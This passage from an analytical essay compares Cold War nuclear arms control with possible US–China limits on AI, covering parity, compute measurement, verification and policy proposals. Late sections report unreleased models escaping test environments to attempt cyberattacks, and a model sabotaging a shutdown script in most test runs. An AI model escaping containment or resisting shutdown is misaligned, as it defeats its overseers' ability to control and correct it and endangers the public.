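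The ministry's position had hardly changed by 16 October 2026. Sputnik's *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026) quotes the ministry's spokeswoman, Mao Ning, as saying that China's forces were not on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia. She called it "unfair, unreasonable and impossible" (in translation) to ask China to join disarmament talks "at this stage". She also said that the United States, with its huge arsenal, had a special responsibility to disarm first.

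Deep cuts by the United States and Russia may not be enough to bring China in. In 1982 China told the United Nations that it would join disarmament after the United States and the Soviet Union had stopped building nuclear weapons and halved their arsenals. Both arsenals have since been cut by far more than half, and China did not join. China can fairly reply that the remaining gap is still very large, but it has not said how small the gap must become.

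Trump described a more specific Chinese demand on 19 November 2026, the day he met Xi Jinping and Putin in Shenzhen. In a Fox News interview quoted in the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), he said the Chinese would stop building but had asked him whether he would give up 2,000 weapons. The next table compares that trade with the Pentagon's forecasts of Chinese growth, assuming the American stockpile otherwise stays the same.

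| Outcome | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at January 2026 levels | 3,700 | 620 | 6.0 to 1 |
| China stops, United States cuts 2,000 | 1,700 | 620 | 2.7 to 1 |
| No limit, Pentagon forecast for 2030 | 3,700 | 1,000 | 3.7 to 1 |
| No limit, earlier Pentagon forecast for 2035 | 3,700 | 1,500 | 2.5 to 1 |

The exchange would immediately give China nearly the ratio it might otherwise reach in 2035 and save it the cost of about 900 warheads. By the earlier formula, China has a good reason to accept this exchange, though it has little reason to accept a freeze. But the only evidence for the offer is Trump's paraphrase in a television interview, and Beijing has not published such a proposal.

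### Is Beijing waiting for parity?

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019 and that the country has built some 320 ICBM silos in three desert fields since 2020. American officials have claimed that China seeks to match or surpass the United States. Tong Zhao, writing for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), questioned whether China still held to its traditionally limited nuclear aims.

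Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 China had more ICBM launchers, the main unit of the 1972 freeze, than either Russia or the United States. By that measure, China has already passed parity. Some of the launchers may be empty. In its 2025 assessment, the Pentagon said only that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into its new fields, which have about 320 silos. Still, a limit on ICBM launchers alone would now favour China, and Beijing has shown no public interest in one.

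Parity in warheads is a long way off. China added about 47 warheads a year between 2019 and January 2026, and at that rate it would need some 65 years to match the American stockpile of 3,700. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) points out that even the Pentagon's forecast of 1,500 by 2035 is less than half that stockpile. Some American officials respond to this gap by saying that numbers are not all that matters. In 2021 a deputy commander of Strategic Command said that the forces in the field and their posture were what mattered. That may be right, but it makes the claim about parity much harder to test.

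American forecasts of China's arsenal have a mixed record. Schneider (2026), in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, argues that American estimates run too low and quotes a former head of Strategic Command who said China had outpaced every one. The commander's claim is wrong for older estimates. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but the Pentagon put the number in the low 200s in 2020.

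China has also made little use of MIRVs, the cheapest way to add warheads to its missiles. It could have deployed them from the early 1980s but waited until 2014, and Kristensen and Korda do not think it has put them on the missiles in the new silo fields. Fissile material may also limit the build-up. Kristensen and colleagues judge that existing stocks could support about 1,000 warheads, and that adding more than 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. Zhang considers this a weaker constraint but still lists the "impossibility of parity" among the limits on the build-up.

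China may still hope for parity eventually, but if it is waiting for equal numbers of warheads before it will negotiate, it is prepared to wait for decades.

### Or for a secure ability to retaliate?

Zhang argues that Chinese leaders have always sized the force against whichever country they saw as the main threat, which in the 1980s was the Soviet Union. Once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it judged its force sufficient and stopped both enlarging it and producing fissile material. China was then far behind both superpowers, and no treaty required it to stop.

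This is the best evidence that China has wanted something less than parity. By then, however, China had good relations with the United States and almost no capacity to retaliate against it. In Zhang's account, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary after 2011 and decided the size of the new force during military reforms in 2015–16. The worry behind the new force was that American missile defences and precise conventional weapons could undermine China's ability to retaliate, which Chinese experts had feared for decades, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2021).

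The size of force that a country needs for retaliation depends on what the enemy can destroy or intercept:

N = R / (s × p)

Here R is the number of warheads that must arrive, s is the share that survives a first strike, p is the share of survivors that gets through the defences, and N is the number needed at the start. Suppose China wants 20 warheads to arrive. If a fifth survive and half of those get through, it needs 200. If better American sensors and interceptors halve both shares, it needs 800, even if the United States adds no nuclear weapons.

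On this reading, China would care more about limits on missile defence than about American warhead numbers, as the Soviet Union did in the 1980s. The condition could also become harder to meet, because each American improvement raises N.

The silos fit this reading better than their fixed positions suggest. An attacker that aimed two warheads at each of 320 silos would use 640, more than two-fifths of what New START let the United States deploy, and could not be sure which silos held missiles. China is also developing the early-warning system it would need to launch the missiles before they were hit.

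But China may already have had a secure ability to retaliate. Kristensen and colleagues point out that its mobile launchers sit in tunnels spread across vast mountain areas, so some missiles would survive an attack even by a large nuclear power. Chinese planners may be less confident of this than outside analysts, or they may want more than a force that can survive. In a review summarised in Semafor's *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, Zhao attributes the build-up largely to a belief that apparent Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness. He says Beijing wants to shake America's confidence in its overall dominance. A government with that aim would want a force that looks formidable, and nobody can say in advance how many warheads that takes.

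Official Chinese statements do not settle whether China seeks parity. A November 2025 white paper says China keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security", but China has never defined that minimum.

### Or is it protecting its secrets?

A third possibility is that Beijing objects to any numerical limits because they come with declarations and inspections. Secrecy protects a small force more than a large one, as it protected the Soviet force in 1964.

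China's behaviour is consistent with this. It does not publish the size of its stockpile, has barely acknowledged the three silo fields, and has not reported its stock of separated plutonium to the International Atomic Energy Agency since 2017. Zhao adds that many senior Chinese officials and experts know little about the government's nuclear strategy.

New START offers a rough test of whether China refuses limits because they would freeze its inferiority, since the treaty's ceilings were equal. Under the same terms as the United States and Russia, China could have deployed 1,550 warheads. Kristensen and Korda think it had deployed perhaps 34 at most in January 2026, since it stores nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. Even if China had put all 620 of its warheads on missiles, it would have used only 40 percent of its allowance. It would mainly have given up secrecy, because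 the treaty required regular data exchanges and allowed inspectors to check the number of warheads on a missile. The test is incomplete because Washington did not publicly offer China those terms.

Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the launchers. Outside analysts have mapped the silo fields with commercial satellites, and China showed off several nuclear-capable missiles for the first time at a parade in September 2025. The number and location of its warheads are mostly what remains hidden. Hiding them also becomes less valuable as the force grows, so China could reveal more if it were confident that it could retaliate. The second and third readings may therefore describe one policy at different stages.

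Political disputes have also interfered with talks. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, but China then declined to continue because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Moscow had similarly cited the Vietnam War as a reason not to hold talks in 1967.

Secure retaliation has the most support of the three explanations, because it accounts for both the halt in the 1980s and the recent growth. China's demand that others cut first fits all three. Its response to offers that Washington has not made would help distinguish between them. Limits on missile defence should matter most if China wants secure retaliation, while a ceiling checked only by satellite should be easier to accept if the obstacle is secrecy.

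### What China has accepted while behind

China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in 1996, when it had carried out 45 tests and the United States more than 1,000. The ban preserved that gap in experience. But China signed only after finishing its designs, and Zhang notes that the present build-up draws on warheads it had completed before it stopped testing. The Soviet Union likewise accepted a launcher freeze in 1972 that let it finish the launchers it was building.

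Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban, which has never entered into force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret explosive test in June 2020. China called the charge "completely groundless", and the treaty's monitoring organisation said the two seismic events it had detected were too small for it to identify their cause.

China's other commitments restrict the use of nuclear weapons or only promise discussion. China has pledged since 1964 never to use them first. In January 2022 it joined the United States, Russia, Britain and France in declaring that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The Shenzhen declaration, which Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) reproduces, repeated that sentence and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that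 the three leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. In his own remarks, Xi left out the usual demand that the others make deep cuts first. That could signal a change, but Mao had refused talks only five weeks earlier.

The commitment on AI dates from 16 November 2024, when President Joe Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It covers only that decision, so both countries remain free to build as many warheads, missiles and silos as they like and to use AI elsewhere in their nuclear forces. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many command and communication systems, and that analysts assume it is used mainly for support work such as maintenance and training simulators.

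Such a promise is easy for a state that is behind to make. China already reserves launch orders for its Central Military Commission, so it gave up nothing it was known to want, and the United States accepted the same restriction. The two governments did not define human control or set up any way to verify it.

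## 2023–2026: what parity in AI would be measured by

A treaty limiting advanced AI would need a common unit of measurement, unlike the Lima statement, which set no limit on quantity. AI has no unit as easy to identify and count as the missile silo. Negotiators could compare how well each country's AI models perform, how many advanced chips it has, how much computation goes into its largest models, or how widely its companies and armed forces use them. In 2026 China was only months behind the United States in performance, but it had a small fraction of the American computing power.

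### Months of lag

Researchers usually express the performance gap between American and Chinese models as time. They take a Chinese model's score on a set of benchmark tests and find when an American model first reached it. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

The latest figure is smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) covers models whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run them. The best of these on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Its score matched one that a model from the American company Anthropic had reached 93 days before that date. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day afterwards. The national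 gap would be smaller if a Chinese company had a better model with unpublished weights.

The choice of tests can change the measured gap by months. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model. The model was about two months behind on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported and about eight months behind on the center's own set, which included unpublished tests (CAISI, 2026). *How far behind are open models?* found a similar pattern, with open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to ability.

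CAISI's method comes from exam marking. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and fits these values to the results so that the model's chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 at 800, on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5's odds are therefore about 14 times better, so it would solve about 93 percent of tasks that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving. But the gap varied widely by subject. DeepSeek V4 was within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests, while on hacking challenges it solved 32 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent.

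The same unevenness appeared in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat the best American models at building the visible parts of websites. The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rated it significantly below the leading models at hacking. A treaty to prevent dangerous cyberattacks would need to measure parity differently from a treaty about economic competition.

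The gap looks even smaller in percentages. Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford University's estimate that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7 percent apart, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, gave about 3 percent in October. But a test cannot show much difference between two models that already solve nearly all of its tasks.

The meaning of a lag in months also depends on how fast AI is progressing. In *On Kimi K3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that the model was about six months behind, and added that "the months are denser now". If progress becomes twice as fast, a trailing state could cut its lag from six months to three without getting any closer in ability, because three months would bring as much progress as six did before.

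The 2026 estimates suggest a gap of roughly three to eight months between released models. The gap between unreleased models could be different. The gap may also widen. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that American export controls and a crackdown on copying could lead to a lag of up to nine months.

### Chips and training runs

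Analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million in 2025.

Google had about 5 million units of computing power, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI attributes more than 70 percent of the total to Google and four other American companies, which rent out some of their capacity, including to foreign customers.

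The largest training runs differ even more. A training run is the computation that creates a model, and its size is the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The table uses Epoch AI's estimates for two 2025 models, xAI's Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. Epoch marks both estimates as speculative. The table also includes a comparison of single data centres from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier, 2026).

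| Measure | United States | China | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance, December 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1's score | Kimi K3.1 Pro's equal score | About 3 months |
| Computing power, about the end of 2025 | At least 14 million H100-equivalents, in five companies | About 2 million | 7 to 1 |
| Large data centre, 2026 | Colossus 2, the world's largest | Huawei's Horinger, with 7% of its capacity | 14 to 1 |
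| Large training run, 2025 | 500 trillion trillion operations | 15 trillion trillion | 33 to 1 |

China is building more of its own hardware. Li reported in July 2026 that domestic companies had passed half of the Chinese AI chip market, but developers still relied mainly on Nvidia to train the most advanced models (*China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*).

### Use in the economy and the armed forces

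Good figures on how much models are used are much scarcer. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek trailed American models in adoption, but worldwide use of Chinese models was rising rapidly. Price is one reason for the rise. The think tank report *Red Lines*, which Huxiu (2026) published in Chinese translation, found Chinese models up to 17 times cheaper than comparable American ones on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models.

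*Red Lines* also judged that Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but that their energy needs and slow responses had prevented wide deployment. Armed forces have little reason to publish how much they use AI, and the same general-purpose model can draft both advertisements and battle plans. How much a country uses AI would therefore be a poor unit for a treaty, although it matters a great deal for national power.

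### Why computing power is the usual candidate

Computing power is easier to count than an AI system's abilities or uses. A large training run needs thousands of chips in one or a few places, with power lines, cooling and fast connections between them. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a site like this is visible, that a treaty could require its operator to keep logs, and that a run produces evidence before the model is finished. The supply of advanced chips also depends on a few companies, so governments could track many of the chips from the factory.

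In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) compared this task with nuclear inspection. For years, inspectors concentrated on sites that governments had declared and repeatedly missed secret ones. Later systems gave inspectors more power to investigate suspect sites and had no known major failures. Baker concluded that checking AI chips could be about as manageable if engineers first developed ways to inspect hardware without exposing its data and software.

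Smuggling shows how far governments are from an accurate count of AI chips. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled. In 1972 American intelligence could count Soviet silos almost one by one. Big data centres are similarly easy to count, but crates of chips are not.

Even an exact count would not measure ability, for several reasons:

- **Better algorithms.** Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025, took about a fifth of the computation that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, released in 2023. It still scored far higher on Epoch's index, at 145 to GPT-4's 126.
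- **Computation after training.** A model can work longer on a hard problem, or many copies can work on it at once. Daley notes that this can add new capabilities without a new training run. OpenAI divided its computing power in 2025 about evenly between running models and research, including training.
- **Split runs.** A developer could spread one large run over ten sites. Inspectors at any one of them would see a tenth of the computation, which might be under the limit.
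- **Copying another company's model.** In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one, and so gets some of its ability without repeating the original work. Mowshowitz thought Kimi K3 was "somewhat distilled" and probably did better on benchmarks than in practice. The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain its weakness at hacking.

These factors help explain how China could be only months behind with perhaps a seventh of the computing power. A follower also needs fewer resources than the leader because it already knows what can be done.

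### Four limits on the same two states

In a hypothetical example, the leading state has 10 units of computing power and the trailing state has 2. Each can put all its units into one training run or divide them among several.

| Rule | Totals at the start | Largest run for each | Trailing state's room to grow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze on totals | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | None |
| Cap of 1 unit on each run | 10 and 2 | 1 and 1 | More runs, but no larger ones |
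| National total of 10 | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | 8 units |
| National total of 4 | 4 and 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 units |
| Six-month wait between models | 10 and 2 | 10 and 2 | No limit |

**A freeze** keeps the ratio at 5 to 1. Both states give up growth, but the trailing one loses more, as with launchers. If each had added 8 units, the ratio would have fallen to 18 to 10.

**A cap on each run** rules out the leading state's biggest projects. With a cap of 1 unit, the leading state gives up every run between 1 and 10 units, while the trailing state gives up only those between 1 and 2. A cap of 2 units wouldn't restrict the trailing state at first. Under the 1-unit cap, the best models on each side should be fairly similar if their algorithms and data are too. But the leading state can still make ten runs at a time and keep the best result, or operate five times as many copies of a finished model.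 The trailing state can catch up by adding chips, which the cap doesn't restrict.

The effect of an equal national total depends on its level. At 10 units, the leading state only has to stop building, and the trailing state can grow fivefold. At 4 units, the leading state has to scrap 6. At 2 units, it has to scrap 8, while the trailing state can keep what it has but cannot grow. Negotiators could also set a cap on runs within a national total, much as SALT II put one ceiling inside another.

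A national total also depends on whether chips are counted by owner or by user. Suppose the leading state owns 10 units and the trailing state owns 2, but the trailing state rents 2 of the leader's units over the internet. The count is 10 to 2 by owner and 8 to 4 by user. China was renting about 1 million H100-equivalents of foreign computing power in 2026, a figure that could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews (2026). *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* (Bresnick, 2026) describes how American hardware also helps Chinese models spread abroad.

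**An equal waiting period** limits time instead of hardware. Suppose each state needs 12 months to build a new generation of model, the trailing state is 7 months behind, and both must wait 6 months after finishing one model before starting the next. Each generation now takes 18 months, so the lag stays at 7 months but falls from 58 to 39 percent of a generation. Both states wait equally long, but the leading state has five times the hardware to use for other research during the wait.

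The result changes if the wait delays the use of a new model and applies only to models more capable than any already in use. The leading state finishes first and must wait 6 months to use its model. The trailing state finishes an equivalent model in month 7 and can use it immediately, so its lag shrinks to 1 month. Like a low national total, this version puts nearly all the burden on the leading state.

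Inspectors would verify a national total by counting chips, but to verify a cap on training runs they would need to know what the chips are doing, which could expose commercial and military secrets. SALT negotiators faced a similar difference between counting silos and counting the warheads inside the missiles.

### Where the likeness to launchers ends

Limits on launchers did not stop capability from growing either, because MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads. But each side could watch the other's MIRV tests, which made counting rules possible. A better training method can make every chip in a country more productive, yet it may need no new hardware and satellites cannot see it.

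If algorithms became twice as efficient every year (again an invented rate), a training run of 1 unit would after three years achieve what took 8 units at the start. A cap on training computation would have to halve every year to hold capability constant. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, acknowledges that such a cap would not stop progress, and imagines governments raising it in steps as AI becomes safer. But if algorithms keep improving, even an unchanged cap would allow more capable systems over time.

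A bigger difference from the nuclear case is that a trained model is a file, which can be copied. A state that wanted another silo had to dig one in view of its rival's satellites. A state with 2 units of computing power might be unable to train a model that took 10, but it could run a stolen or published copy. SALT could require a government to dismantle a launcher and let satellites confirm it, but no inspector could be sure that a government had deleted its last copy of a model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, because discovering a violation after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning".

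## 2025–2026: must AI limits wait until the trailing state catches up?

A rule requiring parity before limits is hard to apply to AI, because China is much closer to the United States in performance than in computing power. Writers on AI policy still cited the Soviet example in 2026, and they drew more than one rule from it.

### Two versions of the argument

The most direct comparison comes from China Books Review's *Before parity*, an essay written the month before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. It responded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding exploitable flaws in software. Anthropic had given only selected institutions access to the model, which set off a race to repair the flaws. The essay deals with parity in a single sentence, which amounts to this:

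1. The Soviet Union would not hold credible talks on controlling nuclear weapons until it had capabilities comparable to America's.
2. In AI, China is in the position the Soviet Union was in then.
3. So credible talks with China on controlling AI must wait until it has comparable capabilities.

The first premise is wrong as a claim about talks, because Moscow agreed to negotiate in 1968, while it was still far behind in both delivery vehicles and warheads. It holds up better as a claim about signing limits on launchers. The essay also includes the qualifier "if the history of nuclear weapons is any guide", and much of it is about steps the two governments could take before China catches up. The essay is best read as a forecast that comprehensive controls will come late, which does not rule out smaller agreements before then.

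Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, make a different claim. They wrote in October, after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. Several unreleased models had broken out of the closed test environments inside AI companies, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. Goldstein and Salib want the two countries to agree on "pacing", meaning a slower rate of progress. With one unstated step filled in, they argue:

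1. China will not accept a pacing deal that puts it permanently in second place.
2. An American threat to throttle China's progress would make a mutual deal look better to Beijing than no deal (the unstated step).
3. So the United States must be prepared to make that threat.

The word "permanently" matters because it means China could sign before catching up, as long as the deal doesn't stop it from catching up later. The nuclear record supports this condition better than a requirement that parity come first. Moscow did not accept the MIRV freeze that Washington offered in 1973, but in 1974 it accepted an equal ceiling that left it room to catch up.

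The two versions also have different implications for American chip policy. If credible talks require parity, anything that slows China down also postpones the talks. China Books Review expected American politics to swing towards stricter export controls that would delay a Chinese equivalent of Mythos. It also warned that the further behind China believes it is, the more reason it has for sabotage. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, argue that the ability to slow China down makes a deal possible.

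### If a lead could last

Some nuclear agreements rested partly on mutual vulnerability, since neither superpower could escape retaliation. Daley doubts that AI offers a similar basis for restraint. He takes verification methods from arms control but not its strategic logic, because the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly.

He tests this on a modest agreement in which each country would declare training runs above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor them. If a large lead can become permanent, the trailing state may welcome the warning. The leading state would have no reason to take part, because doing so would weaken its own advantage. On this view the main obstacle is the leading state, rather than the trailing state that parity arguments focus on.

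An invented example shows how little room for agreement there could be. Suppose the two states divide 100 points of power and security. At parity, each has 50. A lasting monopoly gives the leading state all 100, while a limit that preserves part of its lead gives it 60 and the trailing state 40. Let q be the chance that a race without limits ends in monopoly instead of parity. On average, the race then gives the leading state 50 + 50q points and the trailing state 50 − 50q.

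The leading state prefers the limit if q is below 20 percent. The trailing state prefers it if q is above 20 percent. If they agree on the odds, they never both want the limit, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But the race might also harm both of them, for example through accidents with systems that neither can control:

| Expected harm to each side from the race | Leading state accepts if q is | Trailing state accepts if q is | Both accept if q is |
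|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 20% | Above 20% | Never |
| 10 points | Below 40% | Above 0% | Between 0% and 40% |
| 20 points | Below 60% | Any value | Below 60% |

Even without a shared danger, the two governments could agree to limits if they judged the odds differently. An American government that put the chance of a lasting monopoly at 10 percent and a Chinese government that put it at 30 percent would both accept. Daley similarly writes that monitoring is most plausible while neither side can be certain that a temporary lead will last.

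The Baruch Plan of 1946 suggests that even a state with a monopoly may be willing to bargain, though on terms that protect its lead for as long as possible. The American nuclear monopoly ended three years later.

An AI lead may also be short, since rivals can copy models or learn from their answers. *Before parity* cites the view of Anthropic's founder that Chinese and open-source developers would replicate Mythos within six to twelve months. The paper concludes that the United States should use its brief lead to shape rules that would also bind China after it catches up.

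Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would give up some of the American lead for more caution at home. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined American legislation that would make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the American lead is three to eight months and only American companies wait, a single delay would use up between a quarter and all of it. That loss would matter much less to a government that expects to lose the lead soon anyway than to one that values the lead above all.

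### Eight years or a few months

Even if AI companies produced only one new generation of models a year, a wait as long as Moscow's, from 1964 to 1972, would last eight generations. Any danger the limits were meant to prevent might arrive long before the wait ended.

The wait could be much shorter than that or never end, depending on the measure. In performance, China might catch up within a year or stay a few months behind indefinitely. In computing power, if the American total doubled every year and the Chinese total tripled (both hypothetical rates), a gap of seven to one would take nearly five years to close (ln 7 / ln 1.5 ≈ 4.8), but it would never close if both totals grew at the same rate.

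Americans who fear advanced AI want an agreement soon, but their urgency gives Beijing no reason to accept one before it reaches parity. A trailing state that expects to catch up within months may even find it easier to hold out, as Moscow did in 1967.

The speed of AI does change how much the two countries should prepare beforehand. Daley describes the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that negotiators later built into the comprehensive test ban's verification system. He proposes similar work for AI in short cycles, perhaps starting with separate national or unofficial exercises. Engineers would test what a monitoring system can detect, how quickly it gives warning and what secrets it leaks. This work doesn't require China to have caught up, and without it a willing government might have no workable agreement to sign.

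### A danger to its own maker

Unlike a missile in its silo, which mainly threatens the other country, an AI system that its developer cannot control could harm the developer's own country first. This gives a trailing state a reason for restraint that does not depend on its rank. The escapes that Goldstein and Salib mention are recent examples of the problem.

An older one appears in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), a paper from the National Institute for Public Policy. In 2025 the group Palisade Research tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs without an instruction to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 runs with one. The tests were artificial, and the model was not strong enough to do much damage. But Dodge and Hochberg, who oppose AI arms control,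 accept that such behaviour makes controlling the spread of advanced systems very important.

The danger may still not lead to a treaty. A state that thinks a system would harm its own maker can decline to build it. It needs an agreement only if it would risk building the system to avoid losing to a rival, but would hold back if the rival did too. The trailing state might also see the danger as mainly American, because American companies have the most capable systems. It could then ask the United States to slow down first, as China does with nuclear disarmament, and meanwhile learn from American accidents. A state rushing to catch up may also cut corners on safety.

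The 1963 test ban is the closest nuclear parallel. Fallout from atmospheric tests reached the testing country's own population, and the ban still allowed underground tests. An AI agreement would be similarly easy to accept if it prohibited a dangerous way of developing AI and allowed a safer one, but much harder if the only safe course was to stop.

Beijing has at least expressed concern about control. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) said AI was at the top of the agenda for the September summit because of concern about catastrophic risks. That doesn't show whether Chinese leaders would give up capability to reduce those risks, and no agreement so far has required them to.

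### The case against signing anything

Dodge and Hochberg think China already wants limits because it trails in foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most AI products, and in the hardware to run them. "Slowing everyone else down, while China tries to speed up, is its net advantage," they write. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules.

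*Before parity* expects China to refuse limits because it is behind, while Dodge and Hochberg expect it to be enthusiastic for the same reason. The disagreement depends partly on the kind of limit, since a strict freeze hurts a trailing state that hopes to catch up, but a slowdown it can evade helps it. If Dodge and Hochberg are right, China should welcome a loosely verified slowdown and resist a well-verified one. If China cares mainly about its eventual rank, better verification should matter less to it than whether the limit leaves it room to grow.

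They propose instead that the United States and its allies deny China chips, manufacturing tools, cloud access, software and talent. They cite estimates that Western control of these inputs would weaken by half in five to ten years. They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the section containing those estimates. The same section describes how badly governments police the inputs now, including a Singapore case in which three men allegedly misrepresented where servers with restricted chips were going. A government that cannot track chips would have about as much trouble enforcing an embargo as verifying a treaty.

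Dodge and Hochberg are right that AI is harder to inspect than missiles, because one model can do both civilian and military work. Their further claim, that nothing about AI is suited to ceilings or inspections, is convincing for talent and copied models but not for large data centres. Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which were large, fixed and easy to tell apart from civilian buildings, and fermenters, which can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

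The R Street Institute, a think tank, supports talks but opposes binding limits. Its *AI Dialogue with China*, written a week before the May summit, gives two historical warnings. One is the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned such weapons for everyone. The Soviet Union began a massive secret programme immediately after signing it, which is strong evidence that equal terms are not enough when cheating is easy to hide. By contrast, American satellites could check the limits in SALT I, which Moscow signed the same year.

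The other warning is weaker. In R Street's account, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 left the countries that obeyed it with navies planned around limits that Japan abandoned. But for most of the treaty's life, Congress limited the American navy more than the treaty did, and might not have paid for more ships even without the treaty.

R Street prefers measures like the Cold War hotline, which helped in crises without limiting either side's weapons. R Street fears that talks will drift from such measures to enforceable limits, which rivals could use to overtake the United States. This is close to the parity argument from the leading side. R Street objects to limits that would let China catch up, while Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject limits that would keep it from catching up. If both governments hold firmly to these positions, they can agree only on measures that don't change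 the balance between them.

### What could stand in for parity

By the earlier formula, a trailing state accepts a limit that is worth more to it than building. Parity is one way to achieve this. There are others:

| Substitute | Effect on the trailing state's choice | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Room to grow | Makes the limit more valuable | Equal MIRV ceiling at Vladivostok, 1974 |
| Payment | Adds compensation to the limit | American and British promise on Pacific bases, 1922 |
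| Pressure | Makes refusing the limit less attractive | American ABM programme, 1969–72 |
| An agreement that fixes no ratio | Leaves the balance open | Hotline and test ban, 1963 |

Limits could leave China room to grow through an equal ceiling well above its present level, or through a pause that falls mostly on the leading state. *Before parity* suggests that when a model crosses a defined threshold above the state of the art, both countries should observe a "defensive catch-up period". China would promise the same restraint if one of its models overtook America's.

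The rule treats both countries alike, but as long as the United States leads, American companies would do nearly all the waiting. The delay is meant to give institutions time to defend themselves by repairing their software, but it would also give Chinese developers time to close the gap. That makes the rule attractive to Beijing and hard to win support for in Washington, where opponents could present it as a concession to China. The rule's value to the United States depends on whether China would keep its promise after taking the lead.

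One incentive for China could be access to American technology. *Before parity* proposes using Mythos to check the code of a negotiated list of important Chinese firms in exchange for Chinese restraint. Anthropic's engineers would run the tests, with a cap on use. This would help China defend itself without giving it the model. The offer is rather small compared with giving up a chance at the lead, so it would probably secure only a small amount of restraint.

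Chips would be a bigger concession, but they would narrow the gap that the United States wants to keep. Older chips avoid this problem but are worth less to China for the same reason. Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence in November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese orders were scarce because China was trying to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

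Trade concessions would not have this effect on the balance in AI. The two governments were already discussing tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each other, but these cuts would not improve China's security either, unlike the promise about Pacific bases that Japan received in 1922. A Chinese government that thought AI would decide its future security would be unlikely to accept tariff cuts as compensation.

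Goldstein and Salib propose pressure as a substitute for parity. If China expects to fall further behind without a deal, even a modest limit looks better. Their subtitle's phrase "trade throttling for pacing" implies that the United States would stop throttling in return. The nearest precedent is the American ABM programme, which gave Moscow a reason to discuss offensive limits in 1971.

For a threat of this kind to work, both the threat and the promise to withdraw it must be credible. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Four days later Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. He did not offer to relax the restrictions in exchange for slower Chinese development. Beijing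 could reasonably conclude that the restrictions would continue whatever it did, and that it would therefore gain nothing by agreeing to a slower pace.

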